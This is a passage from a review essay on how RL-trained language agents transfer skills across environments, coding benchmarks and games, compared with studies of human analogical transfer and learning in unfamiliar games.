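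The ALFWorld results are much less informative. The students tested 80 games, so their model's starting score of 1.3% is a single success and could hardly fall further. Xi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model had more room to fall, and dropped from 13.19 to 4.50. The students' training was also weak, raising the BabyAI score by only 5 points, compared with about 25 in the original study. They ran each condition once and tested neither the larger model nor WebShop, where that model's large loss had occurred.

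The students' alternative explanation is that BabyAI teaches an agent to act on the nearest plausible object. In one ALFWorld task, their trained model had to heat an apple. It found none in the fridge, picked up a potato and got stuck trying to heat and cool that instead. This fits their explanation, but the untrained model failed just as often, so the example does not show that BabyAI training caused the behaviour.

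Repeating the students' comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model and testing it on WebShop would address the original result. Several training runs per condition would show whether the fall to 10.25 is reliable. It would also help to count invalid actions. If the model chose sensible products but wrote its clicks in the wrong form, the failure would be one of format, and a short reminder of WebShop's commands might fix it.

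### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment until it stopped improving, then in a second, and repeated this for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. This tested whether the agent would adapt to a new environment with practice and whether it would then forget the old one, neither of which zero-shot tests can show.

The agents forgot little after training in the second environment. Their scores in the first fell by 2.0 points on average, and agents that had started with WebShop lost at most 1.4 points there. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.88 to 71.63, after training in SearchQA.

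Training in BabyAI sharply lowered the untrained model's WebShop score, but it barely affected a model already trained on WebShop, whose score went from 86.50 to 86.38. Agents that had learned something useful for WebShop in another environment lost more. The model trained in TextCraft, for example, scored 38.30 on WebShop, and BabyAI training reduced this to 23.00.

Training in one environment first did not usually improve agents' final scores in a second. Xi and colleagues write that sequential training "matches or exceeds" training in the second environment alone, but this holds for only five of the 20 pairs in their table. On average, sequentially trained agents scored 2.3 points lower. The largest gain was in TextCraft, where agents scored 86.00 after earlier training in BabyAI and 80.88 without it. The largest loss was in BabyAI, where they scored 75.59 after earlier training in ALFWorld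 and 88.79 without it. Some agents may still have learned the second environment faster.

The order of training also affected scores in environments the agent had not seen. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points more on TextCraft and 10.0 more on ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to moving from an easier environment to a harder one. But on WebShop the agent trained in the reverse order scored 10.7 points more, so their explanation accounts for only some of the results.

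They also trained agents in all five environments in succession and compared them with an agent trained on a random mixture of all the tasks. The two sequences they present ended at about the same level as the mixture. Along the way, some agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA, the two environments where training elsewhere had helped least. A developer can apparently train an agent in several environments one at a time without losing much, but this is less useful when the developer doesn't know where the agent will be used.

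### Which environments do the least damage

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent will do in other environments. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they first trained two starting models from it. One had 20 steps of RL on WebShop. The other also had SFT on expert solutions for SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

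RL in one environment usually made these models worse in the others. Of 18 results in unseen environments, 16 were below the starting model's score, so Liu and colleagues were comparing the sizes of losses. The table shows the average loss for the second starting model, the only model they could train on SciWorld.

| Trained in | Average length of an observation (characters) | Average length of an attempt (steps) | Average loss in the other three (points) |
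|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

The two middle columns stand for the properties the researchers think matter. Observation length measures how much information the agent has to sort through. Attempt length measures how much planning a task requires, with every failed attempt counted as the maximum of 50 steps. The environments with high values for both did the least damage. Realism did not seem to matter, since the abstract box puzzle did less harm than the simulated household.

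A model might forget less simply because it learned less, so the researchers trained the Sokoban model for twice as long. Its gain in Sokoban then matched or exceeded the gains of the ALFWorld and WebShop models in their own environments, but it still kept more of its performance elsewhere than they did.

With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The average length of an attempt is also a crude measure of planning, because these models failed most of the time and the average depends heavily on the failure rate. The researchers label ALFWorld medium and SciWorld high, though ALFWorld's average is only 1.5 steps lower.

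To test the first property more directly, they added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts. An ALFWorld room might have a blue wall, or a monitor showing a page from a shop. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same. Scores in unseen environments were higher than without the added text in 11 of 15 comparisons, lower in three and equal in one, with an average improvement of 2.8 points. Only one of the 15 scores was above that of the starting model, so the added text mostly reduced the drop in scores caused by training. It may help because the agent has to learn which details matter instead of reacting to everything it observes. If the text added to ALFWorld came from WebShop, though, some of the benefit on WebShop could come from familiarity with its pages.

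Letting the model reason in writing before each action had a larger effect in some cases. After training in ALFWorld, the second starting model scored 30.5 on WebShop with written reasoning and 1.0 without it. In ALFWorld itself, the first starting model scored slightly higher without reasoning, at 77.0 compared with 73.0. A model that acts without reasoning can learn responses that work in its training environment but may be useless elsewhere. Even so, four of 17 scores in unseen environments were higher without reasoning.

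The SFT preparation protected performance in the environments it included. Training on Sokoban cut the first model's WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0, but the second model's only from 38.3 to 34.0. Performance on Sokoban, which the SFT did not include, became more vulnerable. Training on WebShop left the first model's Sokoban score almost unchanged but cut the second model's from 14.1 to 9.0.

The two studies got different results for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model from 28.59 to 34.31, but lowered the WebShop scores of both of Liu and colleagues' models. The models belong to different families, and Liu and colleagues' Llama models had already practised WebShop, so they had WebShop skills to lose. But that can't be the whole reason, because Qwen agents fully trained on WebShop kept nearly all of their score after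 training in ALFWorld. Perhaps a skill is fragile when a model has only begun to learn it. An experimenter could test this by varying the amount of WebShop training before ALFWorld.

### Coding agents and their working habits

Programming tasks resemble one another more than shopping resembles housework, and coding agents seem to transfer more of what they learn from one set of tasks to another. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) started with Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available trillion-parameter model built for programming, and trained it by RL on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent had to make a requested change to an existing program. In the other 700, it had to produce something in a command-line environment.

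Hidden tests graded the result. For a change to an existing program, some tests checked the requested behaviour and others checked that everything else still worked. If any of the second kind failed, the reward was 0. Otherwise, the reward was the share of the requested behaviour that passed:

reward = (requested checks passed) / (all requested checks)

An agent earns 0.25 for passing 3 of 12 requested checks if it breaks nothing, but it earns 0 if it breaks one existing function, even when it passes all 12.

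Partial credit matters because the RL method compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only perfect solutions earned a reward, the agent would learn nothing from a group in which all eight attempts failed. With a 5% chance of success on each attempt, all eight fail in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of groups. With partial credit, a nearly complete attempt can still score higher than a poor one.

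Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six outside benchmarks. None of the training tasks came from these benchmarks, and four of them appeared after the researchers had collected the training data.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL | After RL | How it differs from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger additions to programs |
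| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Different harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, open internet |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Much longer tasks, different harness |

Scores rose on all six benchmarks. Two of them used a harness the model had not trained with, so the gains did not depend entirely on one set of tools and prompts. The improvement was statistically significant when combined over the independent sets of tasks (p < 0.001), and also for the benchmarks released after the training data was collected (p = 0.004).

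The individual figures are less certain, because each comes from a single run. The gain of 20 percentage points on SWE-Marathon amounts to four tasks. The DeepSWE baseline of 31.0% comes from a public leaderboard, but the researchers measured 26.5% when they tested the same unchanged model. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 baseline is also public, and the researchers did not test the original model on that benchmark. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark closest to the training tasks, was the smallest and not significant on its own.

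Mehta and colleagues then tried to find out what the model had learned. The original model's failed runs on DeepSWE were often close to success. Half passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour, and 84% broke nothing. The researchers read pairs of runs on the same task and concluded that the trained model had better working habits. It kept track of every requirement, tested what the task asked for and not just what it had built, protected existing functions, and found independent ways to check its answers.

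In one task with 20 requirements, the original model wrote nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put both functions where the instructions said and passed all 137. In another task, the agent had to write a program to decompress files but had no compressed files to test it on, so the trained model first wrote a compressor to make some. None of the training tasks involved compression, but all required the agent to judge its own work without seeing the tests.

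These habits would be useful in almost any programming task, which could explain why the gains were so widespread. But the evidence for them is selective. Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved, so the trained model was bound to have avoided the original model's mistake in each pair. The trained model might still show the same bad habits on tasks that both models failed or that only the original model solved. Counting how often each model checks every requirement, across all the runs, would provide better evidence. The researchers also link each habit to a feature of the reward or the tasks, but they did not train a model without those features. They work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks.

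Across all runs, the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. If the trained model does more checking, it must be saving steps elsewhere.

Better working habits should also improve coding when they come from training unrelated to programming. Mehta and colleagues summarise earlier work by their group in which a model trained on long office tasks with several tools, but no software engineering, improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. This is a wider transfer than between coding benchmarks, since both the subject and the tools changed. The gain is modest and, like the coding gains, comes from a company testing its own training tasks.

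### Models trained on games

Language models can also practise acting over many steps by playing games. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of more than 360 games and puzzles, each shown to the model as a grid of text symbols with a legend. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 of the games at once. Its average return on new instances of those games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, where the maximum is 1.

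They then gave the model 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. For comparison, they trained two other copies of the model by the same method, one on mathematics problems and one on programming problems.

| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
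| Games | 63.48% |

The model trained on games gained 7.4 percentage points, even though the test required direct answers instead of moves. It scored 1.19 points higher than the mathematics model (95% interval 0.38 to 2.02). Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that training on games can improve reasoning more than training on mathematics or programming.

That conclusion depends on a weak comparison. The mathematics and programming models were each trained on only 100 problems. With the same number of updates as the games model, training would have repeated each problem about 32 times, while a game can provide a new situation every time. A larger set of mathematics problems might easily close the 1.19-point gap. The interval also reflects only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs.

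The results also depended on the type of test. On Reasoning Gym, the games model did best in games, algebra, graphs and abstract pattern puzzles, while the mathematics model did better at geometry and in a category called cognition. The changes were inconclusive on MathArena, which uses competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, which uses programming tasks. Game training evidently helped with short reasoning puzzles, but there is no clear sign that it helped with work such as repairing software.

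Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *lmgame-Bench*, in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on other games, planning problems and WebShop. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for Sokoban and WebShop, so the effect of training on a game probably depends on the model and its earlier training.

The format alone can make a large difference to how well an agent plays, even without any training. In Craftax, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the game as a grid of symbols, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the gaps are large. An agent that trained with the grid and then did badly with the original text might therefore still know how to play. The harness also affected the score. With a simple record of the conversation, the score levelled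 off at about 11% however much the model reasoned. A harness that kept notes on plans and landmarks and gave advice about the current level raised it to 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting.

### A strategy passed on as text or as code

An agent can also receive a strategy from another agent without any training. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested this with programming languages that few people use, including Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Brainfuck programs use a few symbols to move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid that execution can move through in different directions. The problems were ordinary exercises, such as sorting a list of numbers, which language models can usually solve in Python. Each agent had 80 problems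 per language and could run its programs before submitting them.

The two strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge code instead of writing it directly. In one case, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. The generator could name memory cells and reuse code, so the agent did not have to track every pointer movement itself.

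When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems Opus solved fell from 64 to 27, and the number GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29. The agents' method was general enough to work in familiar languages other than Python. Opus solved 63 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

The researchers then tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. They first added written advice to the prompt, telling the agents to use a generator, build reusable parts, test them, and correct the generator instead of patching its output. In another condition, they gave the agents both the advice and a small library of working code, based mainly on Opus's code. The library included tools for managing memory cells, doing arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many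 of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

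The advice alone changed the number of solved problems by at most four. Opus scored 64 on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. With the library as well as the advice, Sonnet matched that score on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98, while GPT-5.4 mini came close on one and matched it on the other. Haiku gained almost nothing, although it had solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace, another unusual language, without help.

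Sharma and colleagues infer that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the strategy but not write the code it required. This differs from the knowing-doing gap because the better action here was a hard programming task. Haiku may have lacked another skill, combining the library's parts into a complete solution.

The library also spared the agents from writing reliable arithmetic in Brainfuck, which is a large part of the difficulty. The higher scores therefore show that the agents could use another agent's tools, but not that they had learned to make such tools themselves. Sharma and colleagues did not test the library without the written advice, so the advice may have become useful once the agents had the code to carry it out. They also did not then remove the library and give the agents a new language, which would show whether using the tools had taught them to build their own.

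## People and language agents learning the same unfamiliar games

Experiments that tested only people suggest that they readily transfer what they know between tasks that look alike, but do so much less often when the tasks share only an underlying idea. This matters because people are often treated as the standard for flexible learning.

### How well people transfer a solution

Around 1900, many educators believed that hard study of any subject strengthened general powers such as attention and observation. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this by training people on one task and measuring the effect on similar ones. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s until they were considerably faster, and took tests on other kinds of words before and after. In the first paper in the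 series, Woodworth and Thorndike (1901) concluded from tests on six people that improving one skill need not improve similar skills and may even harm them. The effects of practice carried over only where the two tasks had identical elements.

This theory of identical elements leaves open what counts as an element. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied two problems that share a structure but almost no details. People first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. People were then asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays leave the tumour unharmed. The analogous solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour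 from different directions.

About 10% of people found this solution without reading a story, according to a summary of the experiments by Pedone et al. (2001). After reading the story, about 30% found it unprompted, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint to use the story. The story raised the success rate by about 70 percentage points, but only 20 of those points came without the hint. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that people did significantly better with the hint.

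The hint told people that the story was relevant but not how to apply it. Most of them could evidently work out the correspondence between soldiers and rays but had not thought of the story. Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish retrieving an earlier problem from mapping it onto the new one, and researchers use the hint to study retrieval. Failing to recall a useful story is nearly the reverse of the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a practised method when a better one is available.

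People transfer solutions more easily between problems that look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and programming often use earlier examples as guides, while unprompted transfer is much rarer between different subject areas. People's reuse of old solutions in the gem-selling game fits this pattern, since only the prices changed.

An unsolved problem may also make people more alert to relevant clues. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that after people failed to solve a problem, they used analogous clues they came across later, without being told to. But in one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, people read an analogous story between two attempts at the tumour problem, and they were still much less likely to solve it without a hint than with one.

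### Students and agents in 20 new games

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave students and language agents the same 20 text games, all with hidden rules that the researchers had invented. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. Each game describes the situation and lists the possible actions, and the player learns from the results. Players get ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others. The agents' weights were fixed, as in the Atari comparison with people, but most of these agents, unlike the Atari ones, could carry experience from one attempt to the next.

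Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Li and colleagues paid them, offered bonuses for the highest scores, and did not let them use code or AI tools. The agents made three separate series of attempts at each game. Some ran in harnesses such as OpenCode or Claude Code, where they could write and run programs, so they had tools the students lacked even though both used the same game interface.

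The table shows each score as a percentage of the game's reference score, which is the best possible score where the researchers could determine it. The five hardest games count for half of each average.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
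| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best human players reached higher peak scores than any agent. However, they compare the best student in each game, possibly a different one every time, with the average of an agent's three series. The average student's best attempt scored lower than that of 30 of the 31 agent set-ups.

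Choosing the best agent series in the same way would probably remove the human lead. The best of three numbers is always at least 0.58 standard deviations above their average, so given the reported variation between series, counting only Claude Code's best series in each game would raise its score from 81.8 to at least about 84.3. The students' figure comes from a choice among 21 to 30 people. The results show that some students find better strategies than these agents usually do, but not that people in general learn the games better.

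A high peak score does not always show learning. In Primordial Soup, where players look for chemical recipes, the best student got a perfect score on the first attempt.

The harness also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This 17-point gap is much larger than the 2.5-point gap between the best students and the best agent.

### Recovering from a bad attempt

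Li and colleagues also compared how people and agents behaved in the ten games that stayed the same on every attempt. After a player's score fell, the next attempt beat all of that player's earlier ones in 13 of 39 cases for people (33%) and 52 of 238 for agents (22%). People also repeated themselves less. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences of actions, the similarity between consecutive attempts averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents.

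These figures come from the three students in each game whom the researchers picked for having the highest peak scores. A player with a very high peak is more likely to have set a new record at some point, so this selection favours the human recovery rate. The agents were six versions of Claude Opus 5 with simple methods for storing experience, one of which stored nothing between attempts. The comparison leaves out Claude Code and OpenCode. The 95% interval for the 11-point difference would run from about −4 to 27 points even if all the cases were independent, which they are not.

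The best students beat Opus 5.5 in GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make valuable gems, and in Grapevine, where they work out how influence spreads through a network. Both games reward trying something new. After a combination failed in one GemForge run, Opus 5 concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. Another version of the agent tried jade with opal, got slag, and then wrote itself an instruction that also ruled out combinations it had never tested. Like the value learner that never explores, it could no longer discover that its low estimates for those actions were wrong.

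Opus 5.5 did better than the best students in RedEye, which requires a long rescue in the right order, and in Model Auditor, where players test a machine to predict its outputs. Opus 5 solved Model Auditor by writing programs to fit possible rules and check whether only one matched. Over five attempts, one of the two best students ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. They may have run so few tests in later attempts because they were tired, bored or confident that they had the answer. The students could not use code, so this game does not show whether people are worse at exact reasoning with the same tools.

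### The same rules with different characters

In the other ten games, the characters, menus or layouts changed on every attempt while the rules stayed the same. This tests transfer more directly, because a player who memorised a successful action on one attempt would have trouble on the next. For comparison, Li and colleagues had agents play versions in which nothing changed, and measured how many points the agents gained per attempt.

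| Agent | Nothing changes | Details change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when nothing changed, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the details changed. With three series per game, the small differences for Opus and Qwen may be noise.

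Records from the office game suggest that Opus 5 carried a strategy over to new bosses. On the tenth attempt, it used objects on each new boss's desk to predict what that boss would like, and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested every new boss from the beginning and scored 67 before it ran out of actions. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini adopted a rule of always serving the dish at the same place on the menu, even though the menu changed and the king had rejected dishes from that position. Students did not play the unchanged versions of these games, so nobody knows how much changing the details slowed them down.

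### Moves that look good and moves that are good

A player can start making better decisions well before winning more games. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the quality of individual moves in three games where the obvious move is often a poor one.

In Four in a Row, players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. Beginners tend to extend the most visible line and miss threats that take several moves to develop. Othello6 is Othello on a six-by-six board, where the obvious move flips the most discs but may leave the player with few good moves later. In CircleCat, the player builds walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. It is often better to close a gap farther away than to block the space nearest the cat, even though the nearest space feels more urgent.

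A program gives each legal move a value V. One measure, greedy trap avoidance, looks only at positions where the obvious move is much worse than the best one, and counts how often the player chooses something better than the obvious move. The other, greedy value difference, converts the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = e^(V(a)/τ) / sum of e^(V(b)/τ) over all legal moves b

The constant τ controls how strongly the shares favour the best moves. The measure is the average of P(chosen move) − P(obvious move).

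Suppose the obvious move is worth 0, the other two are worth 1 and 2, and τ = 1. The shares are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the best move scores 0.58 and the obvious one scores 0. If the position counts as a trap, a player who moves at random avoids it two times out of three. A high avoidance rate is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the change in that rate over time is more informative.

Guo and colleagues collected games from 32 people with no recent experience of these games. They analyzed 12 players of Four in a Row, 11 of Othello6 and nine of CircleCat, each with at least 11 games. In their last three games, all 12 Four in a Row players agreed with a perfect-play program more often than in their first three. If each player had an even chance of improving, all 12 would improve in about one of 4,096 experiments. All nine CircleCat players became better at lengthening the cat's escape path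 and reducing its exits. In Othello6, 10 of 11 players improved in the most important positions, but only seven improved at keeping more moves available than their opponent, which could easily be chance.

These gains hardly affected how often players won. The median player's win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and stayed at 0% in Othello6 and at 20% in CircleCat.

The researchers also tested four agent designs that store lessons from earlier games, and analyzed 75 games of each kind. The agents sometimes made better moves for a while but did not keep improving. However, the human curves are medians over 9 to 12 people, which smooths out individual ups and downs, while each agent curve follows one design. The difference in stability is probably smaller than it appears.

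Guo and colleagues sort the agents' failures into four levels. At the lowest level, the agent miscalculates what a move will do. In one game of Four in a Row, an agent with a long written strategy announced a winning move that did not complete a line. At the second level, the agent predicts the next position correctly but misjudges which move is best in the long run. At the third, it has written down a good principle but does not act on it. At the fourth, it repeats the mistake in later games.

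One agent's play in CircleCat illustrates the upper two levels. Its notes already recommended closing exits shared by several escape routes, but the agent waited until the cat was beside the edge and lost. It added to its notes, then lost the next game in much the same way. Such cases illustrate the four levels, but the researchers do not report how common each level is.

### Lessons drawn from failure

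An agent may correct a particular mistake without learning anything it can use on other tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured repair and generalization separately in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They gave each model tasks it had already failed three times, including household tasks in ALFWorld and purchases in WebShop. The agent started with no stored experience and updated its notes only after failures. Nobody told it whether it had succeeded or showed it a correct solution.

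After each update, the agent retried the failed task. The researchers also tested it at intervals on a fixed set of new tasks. Across ten models and three methods for storing lessons, agents often solved some of the old tasks but usually made little or no progress on the new ones. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one Qwen model solved 11.1% of its failed tasks on another try, but its successes on 27 new tasks fell from 15 to 13. One exception was a different Qwen model, which raised its WebShop score from 21.6 to 32.2.

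On the websites in the study, agents recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of failed tasks, but some of these recoveries may be luck. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail four times in a row 66% of the time, and will still have a 10% chance on the fifth attempt even if it has learned nothing.

Human reviewers read the lessons agents drew and found four kinds of error. The table shows how often each appeared when two models learned in ALFWorld with the same method, but the examples come from various environments. An update could contain several errors.

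| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a failed method as successful | Recommending a search that used up the available steps | 29.9% | 21.2% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | Missing the fact that it was on the wrong category page | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Losing the conditions of a lesson | Turning "go back before a new search" into "always go back" | 31.5% | 25.7% |
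| Giving harmful advice | Abandoning a repair after three failed explanations | 36.2% | 23.9% |

In one ALFWorld task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its notes, the agent praised the exhaustive search as a success.

Wrong lessons explain only part of the failure. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in five set-ups, using only lessons that reviewers had confirmed as correct. Agents became modestly better at the old tasks, but in four of the five set-ups they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. The correct lessons were often too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, predicted that people would transfer more if they drew a general principle from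 concrete examples, which these agents seem not to have done.

Agents that learned from successful attempts improved more on new tasks than agents that learned from failures, even when the failures came with detailed feedback or extra chances to investigate. An agent learning from a failure still has to guess the complete sequence of actions that a success would have shown it. But the successful attempts came from tasks the model could already solve reliably, so the two groups also practised on different tasks.

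### Which experiments can separate the causes

People may differ from agents in what they already know, how they explore, how well they predict the results of their actions, or how much they learn during the test. Most of these experiments let several of these factors vary at once.

Learning during a test is easier to isolate in agents than in people, because an experimenter can erase an agent's memory. In Learn2Play Bench, Opus 5's score fell 5.1 points from early to late attempts when the harness deleted its history after each attempt, and rose 11.4 points when the harness kept the full history. The improvement therefore depended on access to that history.

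Invented rules prevent a model from recalling a game it has read about, but both people and models still have prior expectations about offices, food and animals. First-attempt scores and a version with meaningless names for everything would help separate these expectations from later learning. Guo and colleagues' games are less suitable for separating the two, because a model may have read a great deal about Four in a Row and Othello.

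An experimenter could test prediction by asking players where a piece will land before they drop it, or by giving them a program that shows the result of any move. If an agent plays well with the program, its problem was predicting the board, but if it still plays badly, it may be choosing poorly between outcomes it understands. In one Learn2Play game, Opus 5 could tell which guests could not share certain rooms but still filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay.

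A player's score depends on both how well it explores and how well it uses the evidence it finds, so comparing scores cannot separate the two. An experimenter could separate them by giving an agent the full record of a student's attempts and letting it play the next one, much as Nikishin and colleagues gave a fresh network another agent's stored experience. A second student would continue from the same record. If the agent did as well as the second student, its own exploration had probably been limiting its scores. If it did worse, the experimenter could add a hint, as Gick and Holyoak did, to find out whether the agent had overlooked the useful part of the record or could not apply it.
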